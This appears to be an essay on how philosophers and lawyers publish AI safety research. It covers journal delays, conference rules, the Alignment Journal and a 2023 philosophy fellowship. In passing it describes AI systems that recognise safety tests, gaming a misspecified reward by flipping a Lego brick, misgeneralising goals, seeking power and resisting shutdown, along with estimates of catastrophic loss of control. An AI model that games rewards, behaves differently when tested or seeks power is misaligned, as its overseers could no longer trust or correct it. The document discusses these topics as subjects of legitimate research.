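In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML took 92 days after its submission deadline to decide on position papers, almost exactly as long as one round of external review at an average philosophy journal. But machine learning researchers know the decision date in advance, as do researchers who submit to FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and they seldom have to wait through several rounds of revision. A rejected author still has to find another conference,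 and its deadline may be months away.

### The tenure period and the pace of AI

Suppose the philosopher's university decides on her tenure after six years, a common period in the United States. If her department counts accepted papers, as Arizona State's philosophers do, production time doesn't matter. In the model, acceptance takes about 300 to 450 days at average journals and about 1,130 days at journals that accept only 5% of papers. She should therefore submit any paper meant for one of those selective journals before the end of her third year.

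She can have several papers under review at once, so the delay does not directly limit how many she publishes, but it makes work she finishes late less valuable. If she first submits a paper a year before her tenure file is due and every journal sends it to referees, she has time for three complete attempts. At PJIP's average acceptance rate, that gives her about an even chance of acceptance, before allowing for revisions. People in temporary posts have even less time. One commenter on Daily Nous said that trying to get papers into a prestigious journal had tied them up for more than a year at important points in his job search.

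AI changes on a shorter timescale. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about eight times during a 390-day wait and 25 times during a 1,220-day wait.

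A new leading model may be only slightly better than the last, so an article does not become outdated with each change. How long it stays current depends on what it claims. The philosopher's argument about systems that recognize safety tests does not rely on any particular model, but a claim that current systems cannot recognize tests could be false before the referees reply. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) similarly expects claims about what AI can do to age fastest and findings about how people and institutions use it to last longer, though he has not tested this classification.

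### The age of the models in published studies

Studies that test AI models allow a more direct measure of the problem. Iacono examined 40 that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated how old the newest model in each was at publication. The median was 395 days for 25 journal articles and 56 days for 14 preprints. The difference of about eleven months is close to what the delay model predicts, but the sample is too weak to confirm it. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of topics, and produced the paper in two days with the help of an AI model and without a second human coder. Preprints can also test old models. In three posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were about 455 to 722 days old.

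*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined a much larger sample of 11,628 records from PubMed, the main database of medical research. About half named a model whose age could be calculated. In these, the newest model named was on average about four months old at publication in early 2023 and eighteen months old in the second quarter of 2026. Some of this increase was inevitable because discontinued models keep ageing, but researchers' moves to newer models offset only about 56% of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred.

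The median randomized trial in the sample had tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to researchers' choice of model. Of the trials, 62% had used a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials and preprints tested models of about the same age.

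This comparison is weak evidence against delay as a cause. A trial that takes two years is more likely to have its model discontinued before publication, so leaving out studies of discontinued models removes many of the slow ones. The comparison also includes only 22 trials. It does show that researchers could avoid part of the problem, for example by designing a trial so that they can replace the model before the trial starts.

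In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the best language model tested in each of 18,574 papers with the best one available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. They identified these papers, which evaluated models in medicine, law, education and other applied areas, from 112,303 candidates found mostly by keyword. The median gap in ability was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released nine months apart. The gap widened by about four points a year.

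Because most papers do not say when the tests took place, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The result depends heavily on this assumption. The median gap is 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. Roughly, a six-month delay would mean that most of the gap at publication already existed when the researchers chose their model, while a one-year delay would mean that most of it arose as they wrote the paper and waited for a decision. The 746 papers that stated a usable date had a median gap of 3.52 points at testing, which fits the longer delay better, though researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully. Gringras and Salahshoor do not try to divide the gap between publication delay, the cost of access and other causes.

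Old results can mislead policymakers when authors state them too broadly. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than just the models tested. When a lawyer relies on such an abstract in an article on AI liability, the delay in publishing her article adds to the delay in publishing the study.

### The case for slow review

Some editors and authors think the wait produces better papers. *Cyberpsychology* says that when it rejects a manuscript after revision, it is usually because reviewers found serious flaws in the methods that were not apparent in the first version. This suggests a single quick reading would have let some of those papers through. On Daily Nous, Flash Sheridan defended a referee whose hostility, he said, had greatly improved his article. Such scrutiny might have caught the coding error in Houlden's forum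 post.

Revision can even make a study more current. Iacono found that several journal articles had added fairly recent models during revision, but only three of his 40 studies had clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor to the original model.

None of this shows that slower review is better, because *Cyberpsychology* is judging its own procedure and Sheridan describes only one paper. Author reports in the APA survey allow a crude comparison between journals. Authors waited an average of 3.3 months for a response from the *European Journal of Philosophy* and received comments on 44% of submissions. At the *Journal of Philosophy*, they waited an average of 7.7 months and received comments on 53%. These reports come from volunteers and do not show whether the comments improved the papers. A proper test would compare the first and final versions of the same papers, at fast journals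 as well as slow ones.

The defence also applies to only part of the delay. The philosopher can learn something from a report even if the journal rejects her paper, but more than half of submissions in PJIP's survey came back without comments. Many of those were presumably desk rejections, which are usually quick. When a paper spends months with referees and comes back without comments, the author has lost that time and has no feedback to improve the paper with. The *Journal of Philosophy* promises comments once it has kept a paper under review for six months, though one commenter on Daily Nous said it sometimes fails to provide them.

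Some philosophers think journals could shorten the process by accepting more papers. A junior academic on Daily Nous argued that high rejection rates cause much of the delay, because each rejected paper needs new referees at the next journal. Easwaran replied that readers have limited time, and that journals help them by choosing which papers deserve it. He reasoned that if readers can manage a hundred papers a year from a journal, more submissions do not raise that number.

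Development economics journals have handled rising submissions partly by publishing more papers. Submissions to *World Development* rose by 74% between 2016 and 2024, and the number of papers it published each year rose from 183 to 289. McKenzie reports that acceptance rates have stayed fairly stable because many of the journals expanded in this way. The *Journal of African Economies* received many more papers without publishing more, and now accepts 3%. Philosophy journals that print a fixed number of pages cannot expand as easily. An online journal of AI safety would not have that limit, though its editors would still need to find referees.

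## Getting early readers and journal credit for the same work

A scholarly paper normally has one version of record, the permanent text that other researchers cite. Its author can circulate drafts freely beforehand, but once a journal or conference publishes that version, other venues will usually refuse the work. A philosopher or lawyer who wants readers this year and an article for her tenure file therefore has to plan for both before submitting the paper anywhere.

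### What a proceedings paper can cost

Computing conferences prohibit duplicate submissions in their instructions. ALT's *Submission instructions*, for a conference on the theory of machine learning, rule out any paper substantially similar to one that has already appeared, been accepted elsewhere, or been submitted to another peer-reviewed conference with proceedings. FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's fairness conference, applies the same test and normally rules out papers under review at a journal as well. Because the test is similarity, changing the title and rewriting the introduction is not enough to make a second paper. The rule spares referees from reviewing the same work twice and stops authors from claiming credit for it twice.

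Suppose the philosopher publishes her paper on safety tests in ICML's proceedings, and a philosophy journal then refuses it. If she works at the University of North Texas, where proceedings papers cannot replace publications, she has used a good argument without adding to the eight publications she needs. A lawyer who had planned a law review article on the same material would have the same problem. A computer scientist would lose nothing, because his department counts the proceedings paper. A philosopher in Poland would also lose nothing, because an ICML paper earns as many points there as an article in one of the most cited journals.

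A researcher who publishes in a journal first cannot then take the work to FAccT. The conference's author guide for 2027 excludes work that a journal has already accepted, even if the author only wants to present it (FAccT, 2026). She has to find her early readers before the journal accepts the paper.

### Preprints and forum drafts

A preprint is the simplest way round the rule because it is not the version of record. FAccT allows authors to post one, and the Alignment Journal, a new journal for alignment research, requires it. The author gets a public date for her idea and readers who would otherwise wait more than a year. Many lawyers post drafts on SSRN for the same reason. The main drawback is that the draft and the article may differ. If a referee persuades her to drop a claim, people may go on citing the draft that contains it. Journals set different policies on which version an author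 may post, so she should check before uploading a version revised after peer review.

Forum readers can respond even faster. They may find a mistake within days that a referee would have found after three months, or missed, so the journal receives a better paper. But the mistake and the correction are public, and a post written for people who know the alignment literature needs a lot of rewriting before philosophers who don't can follow it.

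A forum post can also attract a lot of attention without a formal expert assessment. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord posted "How Well Does RL Scale?", which used charts with some details removed to argue that a method of training AI models was near its effective limit. A themed week on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, drew more attention to it in February 2026. Two months later, the team at The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research that has appeared elsewhere, was still discussing whether to evaluate the post (*Team Discussion*, 2026). The team was also considering a faster, lighter track for work on AI governance.

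An evaluation of this kind would give an author expert reports without creating a version of record, so she could still submit the paper to a journal. But a tenure committee probably wouldn't count the evaluation as a publication, and the journal's referees could read any harsh report before writing their own.

### Public drafts and anonymous refereeing

Many philosophy journals hide the author's name from referees, as FAccT does, so that referees judge the paper without knowing whether a professor or a student wrote it. A public draft weakens this protection because a referee who has read it, or who searches for its title, will know who wrote the paper. The philosophy of AI safety is a small field, so the people best qualified to referee a paper are also the most likely to have seen the draft.

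Being recognized by a referee may help a well-known author, but it could hurt a graduate student, or anyone whose referee distrusts work from LessWrong. The author can reduce the risk by changing the title, posting only after submitting, or not advertising the draft until the journal decides. However, all of these also mean fewer early readers, who were the reason for posting the draft.

Citing the draft is awkward too. FAccT tells authors to cite their own earlier work in the third person, which works well for a previous article. But if the earlier work is a forum post with the same argument, citing it as someone else's makes the new paper look unoriginal. If the author leaves it out, a referee who finds the post may suspect her of copying it. At a journal, she can explain this to the editor, who knows her name and can reassure the referee.

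The Alignment Journal does not keep authors anonymous, so they don't have to choose between anonymity and early readers. Every submission must already be available under its authors' names on arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers, PsyArXiv or ECCC, an archive for theoretical computer science. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate archive does not accept. Unknown authors lose whatever protection anonymity would have given them.

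### FAccT's non-archival option

FAccT lets authors choose between archival and non-archival papers because a paper in the proceedings could prevent its author from later submitting it to a journal in her discipline or a law review, according to the call for papers. The chairs who announced the 2026 call recommended the non-archival option to people who want rigorous feedback before they write a journal or law review article, or who already have one under review.

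The 2027 rules treat the two kinds of paper as follows:

| | Archival | Non-archival |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the proceedings | Full paper | Abstract only |
| Review | Usually three reviewers and an area chair | The same |
| Length | 14 pages plus references | The same |
| References | The association's own format | Any format, including the Bluebook style of American lawyers |
| Same paper at a journal | Not allowed | Allowed under review, but not if already accepted |
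| Presentation at the conference | Required | Required |

The author must decide whether she wants the paper in the proceedings before she sees the reviews. Under the 2026 call, her choice became final when she submitted the paper, and under the 2027 guide it becomes final when she registers the title and abstract, typically a week before the full paper is due. This is risky for someone applying to both philosophy and computer science departments, because the philosophy departments might prefer that she save the paper for a journal, while the computer science departments might want to see it in the proceedings.

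FAccT does not tell reviewers whether a paper is archival or non-archival, so a non-archival paper has to be good enough to publish even though the conference will not publish it in full. Authors also cannot use the non-archival option to present a paper they intend for another archival conference.

FAccT's permission may not be enough for a paper already at a journal, because the journal may have its own rule against work under consideration elsewhere. FAccT also releases the titles, authors and abstracts of accepted papers, so the journal's referees could learn her name while they are still reviewing anonymously. The non-archival option protects the journal article well, but it does less to bring in readers than it first appears to, because the proceedings contain only the abstract and people who missed her talk need a preprint to read the argument.

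### The 2026 conference

FAccT (2026), the chairs' account of that year's review process, reports 985 submissions by 13 January, 21% more than the year before. The chairs rejected 52 for breaking the submission rules. The other 933 received preliminary reviews on 20 February, and their authors had three days to reply. The conference then accepted 109 papers and asked for revisions to 304, giving authors three and a half weeks to make them. It accepted 216 of these in its final decisions on 15 April, bringing the total to 325 papers, or 33% of submissions.

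FAccT's review process took 92 days, including a round of revision, which is about as long as external review alone takes at an average philosophy journal. FAccT is therefore a good choice for a philosopher who wants referees' reports quickly, even if she cares little about the conference itself. But the chairs admit that some reviews had too little detail to be useful, and they want a longer timetable. They also had to deal with authors who were disappointed to be rejected after making the requested changes.

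Of the accepted papers, 30 were mainly about law and policy, 30 about normative questions, and 115 about how to evaluate AI systems. Lawyers and philosophers do get in, but the first two areas made up only 18% of the programme. The chairs do not break down submissions by area, so a lawyer cannot tell whether her chances are better or worse than one in three.

They also do not report how many papers were non-archival. The call for papers says that most authors have chosen the archival option in the past, and the chairs expected the same in 2026. The figures by area do not show how many papers were non-archival, because a lawyer may prefer to publish in the proceedings, and a sociologist whose paper is counted under another area may plan to submit it to a journal.

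Scope is a bigger obstacle for some AI safety researchers. FAccT welcomes work on AI safety as a social and technical problem, and lists value alignment, threat models and liability among its topics. But it excludes work focused on "purely hypothetical concerns", which would probably rule out a paper on whether a superintelligent system would let people switch it off. The philosopher's paper on safety tests has a better chance, especially if she writes about how companies test systems today.

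If she had submitted it to FAccT as a non-archival paper in January 2026, she would have revised it in March, learned of its acceptance in April and presented it in Montréal in June. If she then sent a longer version to a philosophy journal in July, the delay model in the previous section predicts publication between August 2027 and the end of that year. Submitting to the journal in January as well, if it allowed this, would have saved about six months, but its referees would not have seen the version improved in response to FAccT's reviews.

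### Extended versions and special issues

An author whose paper is already in a conference's proceedings may still be able to publish an extended version. The Alignment Journal has adopted the policy of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which requires the new version to cite the old one, go much deeper and extend the results substantially. The author must also tell the editors about the earlier paper and explain the differences. New theoretical results or significant new analyses may be enough, but proofs left out of the conference paper, minor variations on old experiments and extra references are not. Individual reviewers make the final decision, so she cannot be sure in advance.

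These examples suit mathematical work better than arguments. A philosopher who expands a ten-page conference paper usually adds objections, replies and a discussion of earlier literature. A reply that changes the conclusion would presumably count as a significant new analysis, but three more pages on what other philosophers have said would look like background. A philosophy journal may apply another test or refuse extended versions, so it is safer to ask its editor before the conference publishes the paper. The second publication may also add less to her record than she hopes, since a committee can see the two papers as one piece of work.

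A special issue of a journal collects articles on one theme, often with guest editors who know the subject. Their knowledge could matter a good deal to someone writing about AI deception, because a general philosophy journal may have no editor who follows the safety literature. Authors can share drafts while they prepare their submissions. The Center for AI Safety's fellowship for philosophers, for example, combined forum drafts with a special issue. The published paper is an ordinary article in an established journal, so its author does not have to explain the venue to a committee. But authors cannot choose when a journal will announce a suitable theme, and some committee members discount special issues because they suspect guest editors of favouring people they know.

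### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal aims to combine the speed of online publication with the thoroughness and standing of a good journal. It first invited selected authors to submit, then opened to everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). Its homepage that day listed four papers under review and no published articles. The journal had found three of the nine reviewers those papers needed, though it would be unfair to read much into this on opening day.

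The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. In an earlier post on its plans, it expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would receive $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. Someone who adequately reviewed a 20-page paper in three weeks would earn $600.

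Paying referees may not produce much faster reports. Referees for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* already report within about a month on average. Payment could save more time by getting people to agree to review, since most of the people that journal invites do not accept. The new journal's organizers had also offered to pay reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers answered follow-up questions more slowly. The organizers could not tell how much of the initial promptness was due to the money and how much to the conference's deadlines.

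Paying reviewers might make some people respect the journal less. Its organizers acknowledge that academics may see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and that many government employees and some foreign students could not accept them. They plan to let reviewers who cannot take the money direct it to a charity.

Each article will appear with the author's abstract and a reviewer's summary. The summary was called a "reviewer abstract" in the original plan and is now called a "review summary" on the homepage. It is supposed to tell readers what the paper contributes, how it relates to earlier work, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. If the author and reviewer cannot agree on the wording, the author can withdraw the paper.

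The specialist's signed summary could be the journal's most useful feature for a philosopher seeking tenure. Her committee may have nobody who can judge a paper on AI deception, and the summary would explain the paper's importance in a paragraph or two. Unlike an ordinary journal, it would also describe the paper's flaws for any committee member looking for them.

### Which papers the Alignment Journal wants

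The Alignment Journal seeks claims that would still matter if any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong", and especially welcomes work that connects alignment with moral philosophy, decision theory, game theory or social choice. It does not send position essays for review unless they make a strong conceptual or technical contribution.

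Under these rules, the work of the researchers discussed in earlier sections differs in eligibility. The philosopher's argument about safety tests does not depend on a particular model, so it could well be in scope if she states exactly when a test result should change someone's mind. The political scientist's paper on verifying an AI treaty is probably out of scope, because the journal is unlikely for now to review work on governance, societal impacts or the ethics of AI. The same is true of cognitive science, mathematical psychology and research on human–AI interaction, so the psychologist's study of how people read transcripts also seems to be out of scope.

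Moral philosophers may find the boundary confusing. A paper on what it means for an AI system to have good values would fit under moral philosophy, but one on whether a company may ethically release that system sounds like the ethics of AI. The boundary is partly a matter of expertise, since the journal says its topics reflect what its editors know and will change as the board grows. The board already includes the philosopher Seth Lazar, but three of the first four papers under review are largely mathematical, with results on agents' models of the world, imperfect training and panels of misaligned AI reviewers. The fourth surveys the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

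A researcher could in principle present a paper at FAccT without archiving it, then submit the full text to the new Alignment Journal, which allows public preprints. But few papers will suit both, because FAccT excludes purely hypothetical concerns and favors work that engages with society, while the journal looks for general claims that could apply to future superintelligent systems. The researcher would also have to write the paper without text generated by language models, which FAccT prohibits and the journal intends to allow.

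### Credit before the indexes arrive

The Alignment Journal plans to give every article a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps people find and cite it, and to obtain an ISSN, which identifies the journal. Libraries and databases expect both. Neither indicates quality, and having them does not put a journal on a national list.

A new journal may also become easier to find before publishing in it earns researchers points. *Making research published with OJS count* (Alperin, 2026) describes how OpenAlex, a free index of research, has widened its coverage of journals that run on the publishing software OJS. The Alignment Journal is building its own editorial system, so it may not benefit. Appearing in an open index also would not satisfy a rule that lists other indexes, as South Africa's does.

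Whether an early article counts therefore depends on the rule. It earns little or no credit under the South African and Polish rules described earlier, while a British REF panel could give the journal's first article four stars. The University of North Texas asks for peer-reviewed journal articles, which the new journal could publish from the start. Arizona State's philosophers consider how selective and well regarded a venue is, and a journal with no acceptance rate or past articles offers little evidence of either. They might still rely on outside referees who know its editors. In economics departments that look for top-five articles, indexing the journal would make almost no difference.

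The journal Philosophy of AI (2026) is only in its second volume, but it has already attracted philosophers who write regularly about AI, including Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein with "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" and Bradford Saad with a paper on AI consciousness. So a new journal can get good papers before it has much of a reputation. This doesn't show how hiring committees treat those papers, and authors with secure posts can ignore the question. Still, a philosophy department will recognize the subject from the journal's title, which it may not do with a journal that mostly publishes theorems about agents.

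The choice also depends on when a committee will see the article. A philosopher in her first year could reasonably send one paper to the Alignment Journal, since it will have several years to build a reputation before she comes up for tenure. It could also have closed by then, because donors have so far paid for its first year and its organizers hope to make it an independent nonprofit later. Someone whose file is due next autumn has a stronger reason to choose an established journal, even if fewer alignment researchers read it.

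### Leaving the university

Some researchers no longer need journal credit because they have left academic posts. Daniel Murfet, a senior editor of the new Alignment Journal, held a position in mathematics at the University of Melbourne that the journal equates with an American tenured professorship. He is now head of research at Timaeus, an AI safety institute. Others work at AI companies while keeping their academic posts. Jacob Tsimerman works on OpenAI's safety team and is a professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, and Benjamin Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind and holds a chair at Stanford.

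A philosopher with three articles can infer little about her own prospects from these examples. All three men had strong academic records in mathematics or engineering, and Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026. People with such records can probably return to a university if the new job disappoints them. An untenured philosopher who stops publishing in journals for four years would find it much harder to return, particularly in Britain, where a university that hires her usually cannot submit to the REF the papers she wrote at a nonprofit.

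A temporary post lets people try this work first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a paid programme for outside researchers that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Social scientists could apply, and OpenAI asked for letters of reference but did not require particular academic credentials. Ethics was one of its priority areas, but it preferred empirically grounded and technically strong work, which probably favoured psychologists who run experiments over philosophers who work by argument.

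Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI, but no access to the company's internal systems. Each is expected to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. This may be all the publication record a fellow needs if she plans to stay in industry, but to return to a philosophy department she would also have to turn the work into a journal article. The fellowship lasts less than five months, while acceptance at an average philosophy journal takes 300 days or more in the model above. Even if she submitted a paper in her first week, she would probably still be waiting for an acceptance when the stipend ended.

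## What the journal requirement does to what is written

Researchers who need journal articles have a reason to consider editors and referees before choosing a topic, so the requirement could change what they write as well as where they publish it. No one seems to have measured this among AI safety researchers. The most useful case is a 2023 fellowship that paid philosophers to work on AI safety, because the fellows posted drafts online before publishing in journals. Studies of other fields suggest how strong such pressures can be.

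### How the requirement could change a paper

A philosophy journal sends papers to philosophers for review, and they will want to know what the question has to do with philosophy. An author who expects this may choose a question that connects with a debate the referees already know, such as whether a rational agent would resist being switched off. She may drop a question that matters more to AI safety because she cannot think of a referee who would care. This effect is hard to observe because there is no rejected manuscript for a paper that nobody started.

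Slow publication also discourages claims about particular AI models, which may be out of date before the article appears. Philosophers can write about AI systems in general, as the Alignment Journal prefers, so the delay could make their work more abstract. Psychologists have to run their experiments on actual systems, so their findings could be more dated by the time they are published.

Referees often ask an author to answer more objections and discuss more of the earlier literature. Because their advice matters so much, the author adds most of what they ask for, and experienced authors add it before submitting. Philosophers may find the longer article more convincing, but a safety researcher who only wants the main argument may give up before reaching it.

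An author may also remove forum posts from her bibliography because she worries that a referee will think less of a paper that relies on LessWrong, or because anonymous review makes it awkward to cite her own posts. The posts' writers then get no credit, and journal readers cannot trace an idea back to the discussion that produced it.

Philosophers also have reasons to avoid writing with computer scientists, since a joint paper may appear in conference proceedings and bring each author only part of the credit. A philosopher might therefore ask a computer scientist for comments instead of co-authoring, and the paper would lack the experiment the computer scientist could have run.

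Journal delays most obviously harm policy advice. A refereed article on a loophole in an AI testing bill may appear after parliament has voted. If its author also writes a quick report, legislators see the version that no referee has checked.

### The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship

According to the programme's website, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the Center for AI Safety's fellows were to find an unclear concept in the safety literature, analyse it using relevant philosophy, and publish the result to inform strategy. The Center also hoped to encourage similar work in academic philosophy more broadly, so it had its own reason to want articles in philosophy journals, apart from the fellows' career needs.

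*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and postdocs a $60,000 grant, their student fees and a housing stipend for work from January to August 2023. Professors joined as well, and about a dozen philosophers took part for seven months, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #28*. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* records a grant of $1,433,000 in February 2023, recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The money also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (AI systems' resistance to deliberate attacks) and prizes at a machine learning conference. Twelve fellowship grants of $60,000 would come to $720,000, about half the total.

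Halfway through the programme, the fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum to get feedback, as the introduction to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* explains. According to a note on one draft, Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein had help posting it from "Dan", presumably Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center.

The Center reported that the fellows had written eighteen original papers. Their subjects included interpretability (understanding how a model produces its outputs), corrigibility (whether an AI system will let people correct it or switch it off) and multipolar scenarios, in which several powerful AI systems coexist. The Center described the papers as "soon to be published", so eighteen is a count of manuscripts. Its news list for 2023 names thirteen papers, four as journal publications and nine as drafts. At least five of the drafts reached journals the following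 year:

| Paper | Public in 2023 | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants" | Listed as published, 30 June | *AI & Society* |
| "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" | Forum version, late May | *AI & Society*, online August 2023 |
| "Predicting and Preferring" | Listed as published, 9 August | *Inquiry* |
| "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" | Listed as published, 7 October | *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* |
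| "Is Deontological AI Safe?" | Draft, 27 May | *Philosophical Studies*, online 2024, under a new title |
| "Shutdown-Seeking AI" | Draft, 31 May | *Philosophical Studies*, online 2024 |
| "Instrumental Convergence?" | Draft, 14 June | *Philosophical Studies*, online 2024, as "Instrumental Divergence" |
| "AI Deception" | Draft, 28 August | *Patterns*, 2024 |
| "The Shutdown Problem" | Draft, 24 October | *Philosophical Studies*, online 2024 |

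The other four drafts are harder to trace. The Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, a profile of one fellow, names the journal for his paper on language agents but none for "The Polarity Problem", which he also wrote with Goldstein. A journal may have rejected it, or he and Goldstein may have been content with a public draft. It would help to know which, because rejected papers could reveal more about the requirement's effects than accepted ones.

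*Philosophical Studies*, an established journal, agreed to a special issue on AI safety, which gave the fellows somewhere to send their work. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited it and the deadline was 1 November 2023. Articles came out online as they were ready, but the issue is dated July 2025, twenty months after the deadline. The issue includes an article on what AI safety is, by the former fellow Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, which is listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'AI safety'*.

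The fellows mostly took their questions from AI safety and their methods from philosophy. For example, Nathaniel Sharadin examined instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with almost any goal would find certain things useful, such as power. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that Nick Bostrom's influential version needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers whether existing philosophical accounts are adequate. Philosophers who work on reasons for action can referee such a paper without knowing much about AI. Safety researchers should care if no account of promotion supports the argument. But the details of promotion may have little to do with whether an actual AI system would try to gain power, and a journal referee is not in a good position to notice that.

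Journals have also accepted claims that many people in the field would find provocative. *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025), published in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that some safety measures may do more harm than good. It assumes that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), also published in a philosophy journal, makes rough estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Papers like these make it hard to believe that philosophy journals exclude the field's central questions, although they don't show how many similar papers the journals rejected.

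The evidence on co-authorship fits the proposed effect but does not establish it. The Center's list gives a single author for nine of the thirteen papers. The list may omit some co-authors, since Goldstein published "Shutdown-Seeking AI" with another philosopher, Pamela Robinson. It names contributors from the Center itself only for the paper on AI deception, even though fellows received $50,000 for a workshop to bring technical and conceptual researchers together. Philosophers usually write alone or with other philosophers whether or not they study AI, so the pattern could reflect the discipline's habits.

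The fellows published on policy without waiting for journals. Four opinion pieces on the list appeared between April and July 2023, including Sharadin's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which argued that most AI research shouldn't be publicly released. Opinion pieces have less room for evidence than journal articles, but these reached readers while the fellowship was still running.

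### From forum draft to journal article

One of the fellowship's papers shows in detail what happened to an argument as it moved from the forum to a journal. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that language agents, a new kind of AI system, are safer than their rivals. A language agent combines a large language model with files that record its goals, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. The program gives the relevant sentences to the model, which writes a plan, and the agent acts on it. People can therefore state a goal in English and read the agent's plan.

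Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this helps with three problems. The first is reward misspecification, where designers reward the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted an AI system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. The second is goal misgeneralization, where the reward is right but the system learns a goal that fits only its training. One system trained among monsters learned to collect shields as well as apples, and kept collecting shields where there were no monsters. The third is uninterpretability, where people cannot tell why an AI system acts as it does, which is true of many systems.

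To estimate the benefit, the authors start from four probabilities given by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote an influential report on AI risk. Each is conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and on the steps before it, so multiplying them gives the chance that people lose control of AGI with catastrophic results:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
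|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than similar unsafe AGI | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The paper's reductions are judgements about how much language agents would help and how widely people would use them. Its overall estimate is that the risk falls by a factor of about ten, between the factors of 200 and five in the two examples.

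The forum version went online in late May 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had written it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest on the chance of such a catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. *AI & Society* accepted the paper on 3 August and published it online on 19 August, less than three months after the forum post and much faster than the delay model predicts. The article later appeared in the journal's second issue of 2025, under the heading "Open Forum", but committees that count accepted papers could have credited it two years earlier.

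The journal version is roughly a thousand words longer. In the forum version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that language agents have beliefs and desires. In the journal version, they write that the agents "function as though" they do, and that the argument does not depend on whether the agents really have them. They also add a passage arguing that language agents could become AGI if they had better means of acting, longer memories and stronger reasoning. Philosophers would probably object to an unqualified claim about an AI system's beliefs, so the more cautious wording is an improvement.

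The longest addition concerns situations unlike anything in the model's training data. The article describes a language agent mining the seabed, out of contact with people, when it discovers intelligent creatures that the mining harms. It concedes a real danger that the agent would keep mining, but replies that a person might too, and that the agent's written reasoning would probably still be readable. It credits an anonymous referee with raising the problem. A reader of the forum post had already asked what would happen as the world changed and the model lacked the concepts to understand it. That question could have been left in the comments, and peer review may be why the article answers it. The same reader also asked about attacks on the underlying model, which the article does not address.

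Peer review added almost no evidence. The probabilities are the same in both versions, and neither includes a new experiment on how safely language agents behave. In both, the authors report that they tried to repeat another team's finding that a biased question can lead a model to give misleading reasoning, and that GPT-4 did not make the mistake. They do not say how many questions they tried, a figure a referee could have asked for before publication. The argument is also still based on the language agents of 2023, whose underlying models, the authors say, do not know that they are directing an agent.

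The bibliography grew from 25 works to 30, but the forum version had already cited or linked to three of the five additions without listing them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe 17 of the 30 works in the published article as manuscripts and two as blog posts. Only one appeared in a research journal, *Distill*, which specialized in machine learning. The journal that published the article, at least, let authors cite unrefereed work freely. Neither bibliography lists a forum post as such, but both include "Risks from Learned Optimization", which appeared as a series on the Alignment Forum as well as on arXiv. Turning forum work into a preprint may therefore be enough to make it citable.

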